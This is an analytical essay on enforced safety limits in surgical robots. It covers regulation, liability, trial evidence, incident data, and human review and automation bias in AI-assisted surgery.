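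Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper does not mention the agency's earlier distinction between "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after release, and "adaptive" ones, which change. It adds that the proposed approach would almost certainly require new legislation. The distinction is still useful for robots because an adaptive algorithm in the operating room may differ from the version that was tested.

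The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This is harder to justify for surgery than for software that drafts a report. If an update injures one patient in 1,000, a hospital group needs about 3,000 operations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury, and the expected number over those operations is three. Monitoring can reduce further injuries from a badly set limit, but only after the first patient has been injured.

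Manufacturers might not control every change. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a device may be built on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may change on its own initiative. The discussion paper suggests a voluntary scheme in which model developers would file confidential information with the FDA, but sponsors would still have to show that their devices are safe and effective. A robot maker should therefore insist on a fixed version of any such model and treat a new version like any other software update.

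### Who is liable when a limit has changed

When a patient is injured after someone changed or lifted a limit, three kinds of claim are common. A claim against the surgeon usually alleges careless treatment. A hospital may have to answer for its employees, and for its own failures in training, maintenance or deciding who may operate. A claim against the manufacturer usually alleges a defective design or an inadequate warning. Courts can divide the blame among all three, and the rules differ between countries and between US states, but the layer in which the change happened is a natural place to start:

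| What happened | Where a claim is likely to start | What could shift the blame |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon revised the plan badly, within the validated range | Surgeon | The screen showed the change misleadingly |
| The hospital raised a site limit for convenience | Hospital | The manufacturer allowed too wide a range |
| An update widened a design limit without enough testing | Manufacturer | The hospital ignored a warning or a recall |
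| The surgeon used a built-in override and cut freehand | Surgeon | The override was too easy to trigger by accident |
| Someone altered the software without permission | The person who did it, and their employer | Weak access control made the change easy |

If a manufacturer widens a robot's limits and a patient sues, FDA clearance of the change is usually not a sufficient defence, because most surgical robots reached the market through a 510(k). The US Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that 510(k) clearance generally leaves patients free to sue under state law, and in 2008 that the more demanding premarket approval blocks many such claims.

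In 2017, Washington State's supreme court held that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital that bought its da Vinci robot, as well as the surgeon who used it. A patient had suffered serious complications after the surgeon removed his prostate with the robot, and Intuitive argued that it had fulfilled its duty by warning the surgeon. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that changes a limit should tell both the surgeon and the hospital. The surgeon needs to know, for example, that the arm will press harder, and the hospital has to decide who needs retraining before using the robot.

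The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after sale from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as if they had made it. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning, so a manufacturer could not easily avoid liability by arguing that the robot learned a faulty movement on its own.

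Jones and Bramstedt hold that the surgeon remains accountable for the operation. This is fair when the surgeon approved the plan, but much less fair when the robot's force limit rose overnight without notice. The surgeon cannot inspect the robot's software before each patient, and may learn of the change only when tissue tears.

To establish which of these happened, an investigator needs to know which limits the robot was enforcing at the time. Besides recording that a force limit was reached, the log should give the software version, the limit in each layer, its previous value, and who changed it and when. The hospital should keep its own copy, since the manufacturer may be a defendant and an update could overwrite the robot's memory.

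## Do enforced limits make patients safer?

The log of an operation can show that a robot enforced its limits, but not whether this helped the patient. Researchers can look at three outcomes: whether the cut matches the plan, whether the surrounding tissue is undamaged, and whether the patient has less pain, better movement or fewer repeat operations. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on the others. For example, a saw can follow the plan perfectly and still leave the patient with a stiff knee if the plan was wrong for them.

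Clinical trials have measured accuracy and recovery much more thoroughly than damage to nearby tissue, although preventing that damage is one of the main reasons for having a boundary.

### Partial knee replacement

In an early randomised trial of Imperial College's Acrobot, *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement* (2006), Cobb, Henckel and colleagues assigned 27 patients (28 knees) to a partial knee replacement with either the robot or conventional instruments. This operation resurfaces only the worn side of the joint. CT scans showed that the leg's alignment was within 2 degrees of the plan in all 13 knees operated on with the robot, but in only six of the 15 operated on conventionally. The robotic operations took about ten minutes longer, according to *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*.

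Henckel, Alsop and colleagues (2012), in *Seven year follow up of a PRCT of robot assisted uni-compartmental knee*, later examined the surviving patients who still had their original implants, 11 in each group. The robotic group averaged 183 out of 200 on a knee score, and the conventional group averaged 138. By then, surgeons had replaced three conventional implants because of pain and one robotic implant after an injury. Excluding these patients probably made the conventional group look better than it was, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain the robot's advantage. But the comparison included only 22 patients, and engineers from the laboratory that built the robot co-wrote the paper.

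A larger trial at Glasgow Royal Infirmary randomised 139 patients to partial knee replacement with Mako or with conventional instruments. *Improved Accuracy of Component Positioning with Robotic-Assisted Unicompartmental Knee Arthroplasty* (2016) gives CT results for 120 of them. These are the percentages of implants within 2 degrees of the target:

| Angle | Mako | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Thigh component, seen from the side | 57% | 26% |
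| Thigh component, seen from the front | 70% | 28% |
| Thigh component, rotation | 53% | 31% |
| Shin component, seen from the side | 80% | 22% |
| Shin component, rotation | 48% | 19% |

Mako was clearly more accurate, but depending on the angle, between a fifth and a half of its implants were still more than 2 degrees out. The boundary restricts only the cutter, so it can't correct a registration error or stop an implant from tilting as the surgeon cements it.

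*Robotic arm-assisted versus conventional medial unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* (Banger, Doonan and colleagues, 2021) found almost no difference in how patients rated their knees five years after surgery. The median Oxford Knee Score, which runs from 0 to 48, was 40 with the robot and 41 without. However, six of the 66 patients in the conventional group had another procedure on the knee, compared with none of the 64 in the robotic group.

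There are several reasons to doubt that the boundary would have prevented those six procedures. Two were full replacements, one for pain and one for an implant that loosened after a fall. The other four were keyhole procedures, three for pain with a possible cartilage tear and one for a possible infection. Banger and colleagues found no alignment or positioning errors in any of the six knees. The two groups also had different implants, and the doctors who decided whether to operate again knew which one each patient had. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 also looks too low for so few events. Fisher's exact test, comparing zero in 64 with six in 66, gives about 0.03.

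The difference persisted at ten years. *Robotic arm-assisted medial compartment knee arthroplasty is a cost-effective intervention* estimates that 85% of conventional patients had avoided another procedure by then, compared with 100% of robotic patients. Two of the repeat procedures were for infection, which a cutting boundary does not prevent. The robot saved money at any hospital doing more than 100 robotic cases a year, but that threshold rose to 800 when those two procedures were excluded. Mako Surgical, the robot's original manufacturer, funded and oversaw the trial, but according to Banger and colleagues it had no influence on the analysis or publication.

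### Total knee replacement

RACER-Knee, which Parsons, Metcalfe and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in August 2026, is the largest masked trial of a robot for total knee replacement. According to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*, 33 surgeons at ten UK hospitals operated on 339 patients with either the Mako robot or conventional instruments. The patients did not know which had been used. The robot requires two small extra cuts on the shin, so surgeons made matching cuts in the conventional group, according to the university's *RACER Information for Participants*.

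The main measure was the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when patients notice their artificial joint less. Vaishya (2026), in *RACER-Knee Trial*, a commentary by an outside author, gives the detailed results:

| Result | Mako | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 168 | 171 |
| Forgotten Joint Score after a year | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| Difference between planned and achieved leg alignment | 2.0° | 2.8° |
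| Patients with a serious adverse event | 16 | 16 |

After adjustment, the robotic group scored 1.5 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 points lower to 4.5 points higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 12-point difference, and the result rules out a benefit that large in the first year. The robotic operations took 10.5 minutes longer and cost about £950 more.

One possible explanation is that 0.8 degrees is too small an improvement for patients to feel. Another is that surgeons are accurately following plans that specify the wrong position. Edward Davis, one of the trial's two chief investigators, says surgeons need to better understand the ideal position for each patient. If he is right, a better plan could make the same boundary more useful. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the trial, and Stryker paid the extra costs of robotic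 surgery but took no part in analysing the results. The team will follow the patients for ten years, which matters because the Glasgow difference appeared in repeat surgery and not in how patients felt.

RASKAL, an Australian trial, compared Mako with a stronger alternative, computer navigation. Navigation tracks the bone and instruments and shows the surgeon the planned cut, but has no arm to hold the saw there. The protocol, MacDessi, Harris and colleagues' *Robotic-assisted surgery and kinematic alignment in total knee arthroplasty (RASKAL study)* (2020), describes a design that compares the robot with navigation and, at the same time, compares two philosophies of aligning the implant.

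*From My Perspective™…The Incision Point…The Robot in the Room* (Meneghini, 2026), an editorial by a knee surgeon, reports results for 303 patients treated by 14 surgeons. After two years, the robot and navigation groups differed by 2.8 points on a questionnaire about pain, function and quality of life, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.137). The surgeons still preferred the robot in 82% of cases. Meneghini warns against treating that preference as evidence of benefit, because surgeons can be biased towards impressive tools.

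*Functional and radiological outcomes of computer-assisted and handheld robotic total knee arthroplasty* (2025) found a similar pattern in a trial that compared a handheld robot with navigation in 200 patients. The thigh component's rotation was accurate in 46% of robotic knees and 25% of navigated ones. After two years the robotic group scored significantly higher on three questionnaires, but the differences were too small for patients to consider important.

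Smaller trials comparing robots with conventional instruments have had mixed results. Galloway, Smith and Deehan (2024), in *Patients undergoing robotic arm-assisted total knee arthroplasty have a greater improvement*, randomised 100 patients and found more pain relief with a robotic arm but no better function. Bollars, Nathwani and colleagues, in *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes*, report an advantage for a handheld robot after one year. OrthoEvidence's *Better radiological outcomes but equal clinical function of a novel knee arthroplasty* (2025) summarises a trial of 139 patients in which another robot gave better alignment but equal function. RACER-Knee deserves more weight than any one of these trials because it was larger and carefully masked.

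### Did the boundary spare any tissue?

The trials provide much less evidence on this question. In RACER-Knee, about 9.5% of patients in each group had a serious adverse event. With groups of this size, the true rates could differ by about six percentage points in either direction. Serious adverse events also include problems such as blood clots, which have little to do with where the saw cut.

The most relevant result, from RASKAL, concerns the posterior cruciate ligament, which attaches to the back of the shin bone, close to where the saw finishes its cut. Functional alignment adapts the implant's position to the patient's own knee. Among patients whose surgeons used it, the ligament was intact in 94% of the robotic group and 69% of the navigation group, according to Meneghini. Both groups had computer guidance, so the robotic arm is a plausible reason for the difference. Surgeons would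 still prefer not to cut the ligament by accident, even though the group with more intact ligaments did not report better knees after two years.

Trials of this size can't measure protection against the worst injuries. Suppose a conventional saw damages the artery behind the knee in one operation in 1,000, and a boundary halves that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 47,000 patients in each group. (The rate is invented, but any rare injury leads to a similar problem.)

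### Why these trials can't isolate the limit

Each trial compared a complete robot with another way of operating, so the groups differed in more than the boundary:

| Trial | Control group | Other differences between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Conventional instruments, same implant | Computer registration, and an arm that steadies the cutter |
| Glasgow | Conventional instruments, different implant | The implant, planning on a CT model, and help from a company technician |
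| RACER-Knee | Conventional instruments, same implant | Computer planning and tracking, and an arm that positions the saw |
| RASKAL | Computer navigation | An arm that positions the saw |

Even in RASKAL, the arm both holds the saw at the planned angle, which makes the cut more accurate, and stops the blade at the boundary, which protects the ligament. A robot that only held the angle might produce the same alignment. A boundary might also prevent injuries while another part of the system, such as the extra incisions, does enough harm to hide the benefit.

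A trial that isolated the limit would use the same robot and the same methods of scanning, planning and registration for every patient. Just before the first cut, a computer would randomly assign the patient to have the boundary on or off. With it off, the arm would still hold the saw at the right angle and the screen would still show the boundary, but the robot would not stop the blade there. Someone who did not know the assignment would then examine photographs of the ligaments, and a CT scan would measure the cut independently of the robot's tracking. Patients whose surgeons stopped using the robot would stay in their original group, so that harm from stoppages would count too.

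For ligament damage, such a trial could be quite small. If the boundary accounts for the whole difference in RASKAL, about 35 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the boundary accounts for half, each group would need about 105.

A trial that switches off an enforced boundary would remove a safeguard that may protect patients. An ethics committee might accept this where surgeons already operate without a boundary, but would probably reject it for a saw near an artery. Researchers could avoid the problem with a silent boundary, which the software calculates and records but does not enforce. On a console robot that has no forbidden regions today, this would not remove any existing protection. Researchers could measure how often surgeons cross the boundary and how often they injure something when they do. However, some surgeons might work faster and closer to the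 boundary if they knew the robot would stop them, and a silent boundary could not detect this effect.

### Experiments with the boundary on and off

In the laboratory, researchers can switch the boundary off without risk to a patient. Leibrandt, Marcus and colleagues describe two experiments with a hand-guided robotic arm in *Implicit Active Constraints for a Compliant Surgical Manipulator*. In one, ten novices steered a rigid shaft down a narrow corridor into a model brain and touched three targets. In the other, 11 novices tried to hold the tool 3 mm above targets on a model knee while a motor bent and straightened the joint. All participants worked both with and without the boundary, in random order.

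| Average result | Boundary on | Boundary off |
|---|---|---|
| Brain: deepest intrusion into the forbidden region | 0.0 mm | 3.16 mm |
| Brain: time inside the region | 0.0 s | 1.43 s |
| Brain: distance from the target | 0.99 mm | 0.95 mm |
| Moving knee: deepest intrusion | 1.28 mm | 4.06 mm |
| Moving knee: time inside the region | 3.79 s | 13.43 s |
| Moving knee: distance from the moving target | 3.34 mm | 6.71 mm |

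In the brain model, the boundary kept every tool out without making the participants less accurate at the target. This was partly because the force began a set distance before the edge, so the tool could sink into the springy zone without crossing the real limit. In the moving knee, which was harder, the boundary reduced intrusions by about two thirds.

These experiments isolate the effect of a boundary far better than the clinical trials do, but on an easier problem. They measured intrusions into a digital region, so a misplaced boundary could have produced equally good results. All the participants were novices, and the virtual cylinder that Iacono and colleagues tested made a significant difference only for novice surgeons. A boundary may therefore protect trainees much more than the specialists who usually take part in trials.

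By contrast, *Evidence for robots* describes a bone surgery experiment in which 16 surgeons performed partial knee replacements on dry bones over three weeks, using either a constrained robot or conventional tools. Both groups became faster, but the robot group made smaller errors, and the researchers concluded that the robot helped regardless of experience. Like the clinical trials, though, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the robot's boundary, because the conventional group had no robot at all.

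### The Therac-25 accidents

The most persuasive evidence that a limit can save lives comes from the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that lacked one. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six known patients in the United States and Canada, three of whom died from their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

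The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a very strong electron beam at a metal target between the source and the patient. If this beam fired without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied on software.

At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within a few seconds. One part of the software did not register the correction because it was still setting the magnets. The machine then fired the strong beam without the target in place. Instead of the prescribed 180 rads, the patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000. The screen showed only an obscure error code, and the operator, who was used to minor faults, resumed the treatment.

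The Therac-20 contained the same programming error, but on that machine the wrong setup blew a fuse or tripped a breaker, and no patient received an overdose. This comes close to the missing trial, because two machines shared a fault and only the one with independent limits stopped it from reaching the patient. The comparison is imperfect because the machines differed in other ways, but the mechanism is clear enough to make it convincing.

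The case for enforced limits is strongest when they are simple to define and measure, such as the position of a metal target or the strength of a beam. It is weaker for a forbidden region around a bile duct because the software has to estimate where the duct is. If that estimate is wrong, even an interlock that always works may not protect the duct.

### The ROBODOC hip trial

Robots can also injure patients while they carry out the plan accurately. Honl and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Robotic-Assisted and Manual Implantation of a Primary Total Hip Replacement*, randomised 154 patients to have the thigh bone prepared by ROBODOC or by hand. Of the 74 robotic operations, 13 (18%) ended with the surgeon converting to manual technique because the system had failed. The other 61 compared with the 80 manual operations as follows:

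| Result | Robotic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Average operating time | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Patients whose hip dislocated | 11 (18%) | 3 (4%) |
| Patients needing repeat surgery for dislocation or a severe limp | 8 (13%) | 0 |

The robot matched leg lengths better, but its patients had more than four times the rate of dislocation. When surgeons reoperated on the dislocated hips, they found in every case a torn tendon from a muscle that steadies the hip. Honl and colleagues suspected that muscle damage during the robotic operation had caused the dislocations. The mill followed its path through the bone, but its envelope did not cover the surrounding muscle. A robot can be more accurate without reducing tissue damage or improving recovery.

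The comparison leaves out the 13 conversions, so designers can't use the trial to judge how dangerous it was to stop partway through. The exclusion doesn't explain the difference in dislocation rates, because even if none of those 13 hips had dislocated, the robotic rate would be 11 in 74, or 15%.

The 18% also includes different kinds of failure. A robot that stops because of a real fault may have protected the patient, even though the operation takes longer, while one that stops because of a faulty sensor has only caused a delay. To judge a limit fairly, researchers would need to know how many stops were necessary.

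### What incident reports add

Trials involve too few patients to reveal rare failures, so researchers also study reports sent to the FDA. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, most of them about da Vinci robots. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions.

Different malfunctions have different implications for an operating envelope:

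| Malfunction | Share of reports | Relevance to enforced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 14.7% | Limits on tool position would not prevent most of these |
| Electricity arced from an instrument | 10.5% | Energy escaped from where it should have stayed |
| An instrument moved or operated unintentionally | 8.6% | An independent check on movement might catch some |
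| The system reported an error | 5.0% | Some of these are the robot's own safety checks at work |
| The video or imaging failed | 2.6% | The surgeon can no longer see whether a limit is holding |

In 1,104 of the reports (10.4%), the malfunction interrupted the operation. Surgeons switched to another technique in 7.3% of all reports, restarted the system in 3.1% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%, and some operations fell into more than one category. These figures show that stoppages affect patients, but not that the robots stop too readily.

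The percentages are shares of reports, not of operations. In the analysis of hip replacements described earlier, 13.6% of reports involved a conversion to manual technique, nearly twice the share that Alemzadeh and colleagues found. This difference does not show that hip robots fail twice as often, because hip surgeons may report different kinds of event or find it easier to convert when the joint is already open.

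Calculating a rate requires the number of operations performed, which Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated from the manufacturer's figures. They arrived at about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 procedures. The count of injuries and deaths is also uncertain, because many events never reach the database. US rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report certain events, but surgeons can choose whether to report, and someone first has to recognise that the device may have been involved. If only one in five injuries and deaths were reported, the true rate would be over 400 per 100,000. Reporting can also surge after a lawsuit or a news story, even if the robots have not changed.

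An adverse event report also rarely establishes the cause of harm. A patient may die after a robotic operation because of an existing illness, a surgical error or a fault in the robot, and it is often impossible to tell which from a short description. Enforced limits make the cause harder to identify. After a registration error, the saw may cut a ligament without the robot logging a violation, and the hospital might then report a surgical complication or nothing at all.

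Recalls can be more informative about causes, because the manufacturer has to identify what needs correcting. But the number of recalls also depends on how carefully a manufacturer looks for faults and how many robots it has sold. A company that finds a weak brake in testing and recalls the affected robots may appear less safe than one that has not noticed the same problem.

Incident databases are also biased against limits, because a successful stop leaves no injury to report. Suppose a boundary stops 1,000 movements in a year. Of these, 100 would have cut something important, and 20 were necessary, so blocking them forced a conversion each time. The database might contain all 20 conversions and none of the 100 prevented injuries.

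The robot's logs could fill part of this gap. Manufacturers could publish how often each limit stops a tool per 1,000 operations, and independent surgeons could review a random sample of the recordings to judge what would have happened without the stop. The surgeons would sometimes disagree, particularly when blood hides the anatomy, but even a rough count would indicate whether a limit mostly prevents injuries or mostly interrupts safe operations. Neither the clinical trials nor the incident reports can currently show this.

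## Does human authorisation catch errors?

A limit that can block a necessary movement needs an override, and designers usually let a person decide when to use it. This adds safety only if the person notices that a request to exceed the limit is unsafe, has time to judge it and is willing to refuse. If, for illustration, each of these conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the person would stop only about half of the unsafe requests (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Experiments have mostly measured whether people notice errors, and their participants usually have plenty of time and no senior colleague to contradict.

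### Wrong suggestions in gallbladder surgery

In an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy*, Morais, Godbole and colleagues showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. Overlays imitating AI output suggested where to cut, and some were wrong. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones, according to *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary of the paper in the surgical newsletter STITCHES.

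The surgeons accepted 60.6% of the wrong suggestions, but they also rejected nearly a quarter of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 65.4%, which implies that they judged about 160 correct suggestions. They would then have rejected about 37 correct suggestions and 28 wrong ones, so more than half of their rejections were mistakes. A surgeon who accepted every suggestion would have scored about 69%. Difficulty telling correct suggestions from wrong ones explains these figures at least as well as excessive trust does.

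An acceptance rate also can't show how many errors the suggestions caused, because a surgeon might have chosen the same wrong place unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, addressed this by generating suggestions in the control group without showing them to the doctors. Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion made the matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who didn't see the wrong suggestion still made the matching diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but if the percentages are roughly right, about 70% of the first group's matching errors would have happened anyway.

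Still frames leave out much of what a surgeon would use to check an overlay. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* points out that pulling on tissue changes how structures lie, dissection gradually reveals them, and blood or smoke can hide them again. The surgeon also draws on touch and earlier scans. During an operation, a surgeon who doubts an overlay can lift the gallbladder and look behind it, but is also holding instruments and may be dealing with bleeding. The acceptance rate in practice could therefore be higher or lower than 60.6%.

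Another limitation is that the AI was a mock system, and about 31% of its suggestions were wrong. Surgeons would probably soon stop using a real system with that record. They might trust a system that was wrong 1% of the time much more, which could make its rare errors harder to catch. A real system's accuracy can also depend on who is using it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* reports that when 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% between operators. Surgeons similarly change the software's input when they move the endoscope.

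A trial record republished on the website Syfrah describes a trial that displays AI overlays on a monitor during live gallbladder operations, marking safe areas of dissection in green and unsafe ones in red. Surgeons can have the overlays turned off at any point. The trial could show how surgeons use live suggestions, although researchers could hardly introduce deliberate errors during a patient's operation to test whether surgeons catch them.

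### Does expertise protect against automation bias?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, says the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues provides the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

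| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. The run of ten correct suggestions may have contributed to these errors, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's first interactions with a system strongly shape how they treat it later.

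Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, 2026), 28 pathology experts gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, and wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 7% of cases. Time pressure made these reversals more severe but not more frequent. A review, *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, cites a figure of 6% from a study of a diagnostic system. Both percentages are narrower measures than the 60.6%, because they count only cases in which someone abandoned a correct answer.

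The choice of participants matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did a task from their own work. This is a reason to doubt that laboratory results apply to surgeons, but the mammogram study is hard to dismiss on those grounds because radiologists rate mammograms as part of their job.

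Correct suggestions can also help people. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, five trainees correctly answered 58% of questions about a safe starting point for dissection when they watched ordinary gallbladder videos and 90% when the videos had AI overlays. Specialists may benefit less. In one video from *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons with a certificate in keyhole surgery recognised an injury 70.4% of the time with an overlay and 84.6% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that overlays can distract experienced surgeons.

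### A thousand requests

Suppose that surgeons make 1,000 requests to pass a limit, 50 of them unsafe, and that reviewers accept unsafe and sound requests at the same rates as surgeons in the gallbladder experiment accepted wrong and correct overlays. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the experiment did not involve requests to pass a limit and the figure of 50 is invented.

| | Accepted | Refused |
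|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe requests | 30 | 20 |
| 950 sound requests | 731 | 219 |

Review lowers the share of unsafe requests from 5% to about 4% (30 of the 761 accepted). The reviewers refuse 11 safe requests for every unsafe one they stop.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm *H* of an unsafe movement and the harm *C* of refusing a needed one. In the earlier examples, *H* was twice *C* for the gallbladder operation and 100 times *C* for the knee replacement. The table gives the total harm in units of *C*, assuming that a refusal always prevents the unsafe movement:

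| Rule | *H* = 2*C* | *H* = 15*C* | *H* = 100*C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit every request | 100 | 750 | 5,000 |
| Ask a human reviewer | 279 | 669 | 3,219 |
| Refuse every request | 950 | 950 | 950 |

With these acceptance rates, review is the best rule only if an unsafe movement is between about 11 and 24 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. Below that range it is better to permit every request, and above it a hard limit is better. If better reviewers accepted 10% of unsafe requests and 95% of sound ones, the range would widen to between about 1 and 180 times.

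### Evidence from infusion pumps

Hospitals have used hard and soft limits for years on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein. Although these pumps are not robots, they show how busy staff respond to limits they encounter every day. A committee of pharmacists, doctors and nurses typically sets the limits for each drug, often with different values for different wards, and stores them in the pump's drug library. A nurse can override the warning at a soft limit but has to change a dose beyond a hard one.

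*A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients* (Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues, 2005) used the same pumps throughout 744 heart surgery admissions but switched the warnings on in some periods and off in others. Serious medication errors occurred 2.03 times per 100 patient-pump-days with the warnings and 2.41 times without them, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason the trial found no clear benefit is that nurses bypassed the drug library for 25% of infusions, which left those infusions without limits. Researchers have yet to run a similar trial on surgical boundaries.

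Hard limits have a better record. In *Impact of implementing smart infusion pumps in a pediatric intensive care unit*, Manrique-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Galindo and colleagues (2013) analysed 17 months of pump logs from a hospital in Madrid. The pumps intercepted 92 programming errors, about 97% of them doses or rates above a hard limit. Reviewers judged that 49% of the errors could have had moderate, serious or catastrophic consequences. Staff used the drug library for only 78% of infusions, so the limits could not have caught errors in the rest. In a systematic review, *Benefits and Risks of Using Smart Pumps to Reduce Medication Error Rates*, Ohashi, Dalleur and colleagues (2014) conclude that soft limits are less effective than hard ones because staff override soft limits so often.

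A high override rate may mean that the limit is wrong rather than that staff are careless. The best figures come from prescribing software, which gives similar warnings. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that doctors had overridden 52.6% of more than 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate. The figure was 12% for warnings about doses in patients with poor kidney function and 92% for allergy warnings, perhaps because many of the recorded allergies were minor or out of date. A hospital that counted only overrides could not tell which types of warning needed correcting and which ones doctors were wrongly ignoring.

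The lessons from pumps apply best to limits that people enter as numbers, such as a hospital's force limit or the depth of a planned cut, because a misplaced decimal point is as easy to catch there as in a drug dose. Robot manufacturers and hospitals could also copy the committees, which can review the logs and adjust limits that staff keep overriding for good reasons. They should also count how often surgeons put the robot aside, because this bypasses the limit without recording an override in the log.

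The lessons apply less well to movement near a forbidden region. A committee can choose a maximum dose from experience with thousands of patients, but a boundary around a bile duct has to be in the right place for one patient and may move during the operation. A surgeon with a bleeding artery also may not have the half minute that a nurse can usually take to check a dose.

### Supervising a robot that keeps moving

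A robot that needs confirmation before a step can wait for it, but one that carries out a task by itself keeps moving while its supervisor works out whether something is wrong. Researchers have studied how people take over from automation much more in cars than in operating rooms. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and tended to take longer if they had been busy with another task.

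Surgeons watching a screen with a hand near the controls might react faster, but an instrument moving at 5 mm/s travels almost 10 mm in 1.9 seconds, so a person can't protect a margin of 2 or 3 mm by watching and reacting. The robot must either enforce that margin itself or pause before the dangerous step, as STAR did before firing its needle.

Automation can reduce a supervising surgeon's workload, but the surgeon may then pay less attention. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes following a wrong recommendation from failing to act because the system gave no alert. The second error is the greater danger for a supervisor, because nothing prompts them to question the system. A robot could adapt to the surgeon's workload, and *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* reports that AI models can assess workload from physiological signals with 65% to 79% accuracy.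 A robot that used such a model to time its prompts would misjudge the surgeon's workload 21% to 35% of the time.

A supervisor who rarely operates may also become worse at taking over. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors in Poland before and after their hospitals introduced AI assistance. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the decline.

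*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* argues that the critical test of a trainee is whether performance persists once the guidance is removed. The same test would suit anyone who supervises a robot, so a hospital that relies on surgeons to finish operations by hand should regularly check that they still can.

### Interfaces to monitor, verify and intervene

Cho and colleagues argue that engineers have put far more effort into what robots can do than into how surgeons can check them. They propose "human-centered assurance", meaning methods and interfaces that let surgeons monitor a robot, verify what it is about to do and intervene. Their review includes examples of each:

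| Purpose | Example |
|---|---|
| Monitor | A map that shows where the registration is reliable and where it is not |
| Verify | A simulation that previews the robot's movement on a model of the patient |
| Intervene | An augmented-reality display on which the surgeon can move the planned path of a screw |

A better display may not be enough. In earlier experiments on registration for spine surgery, people could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough for reliable checking. Experiments on the pelvis gave similar results. Software is not a complete substitute for human checking either. Cho and colleagues describe an automated check that failed in more than 6% of cases, even in the application it was designed for.

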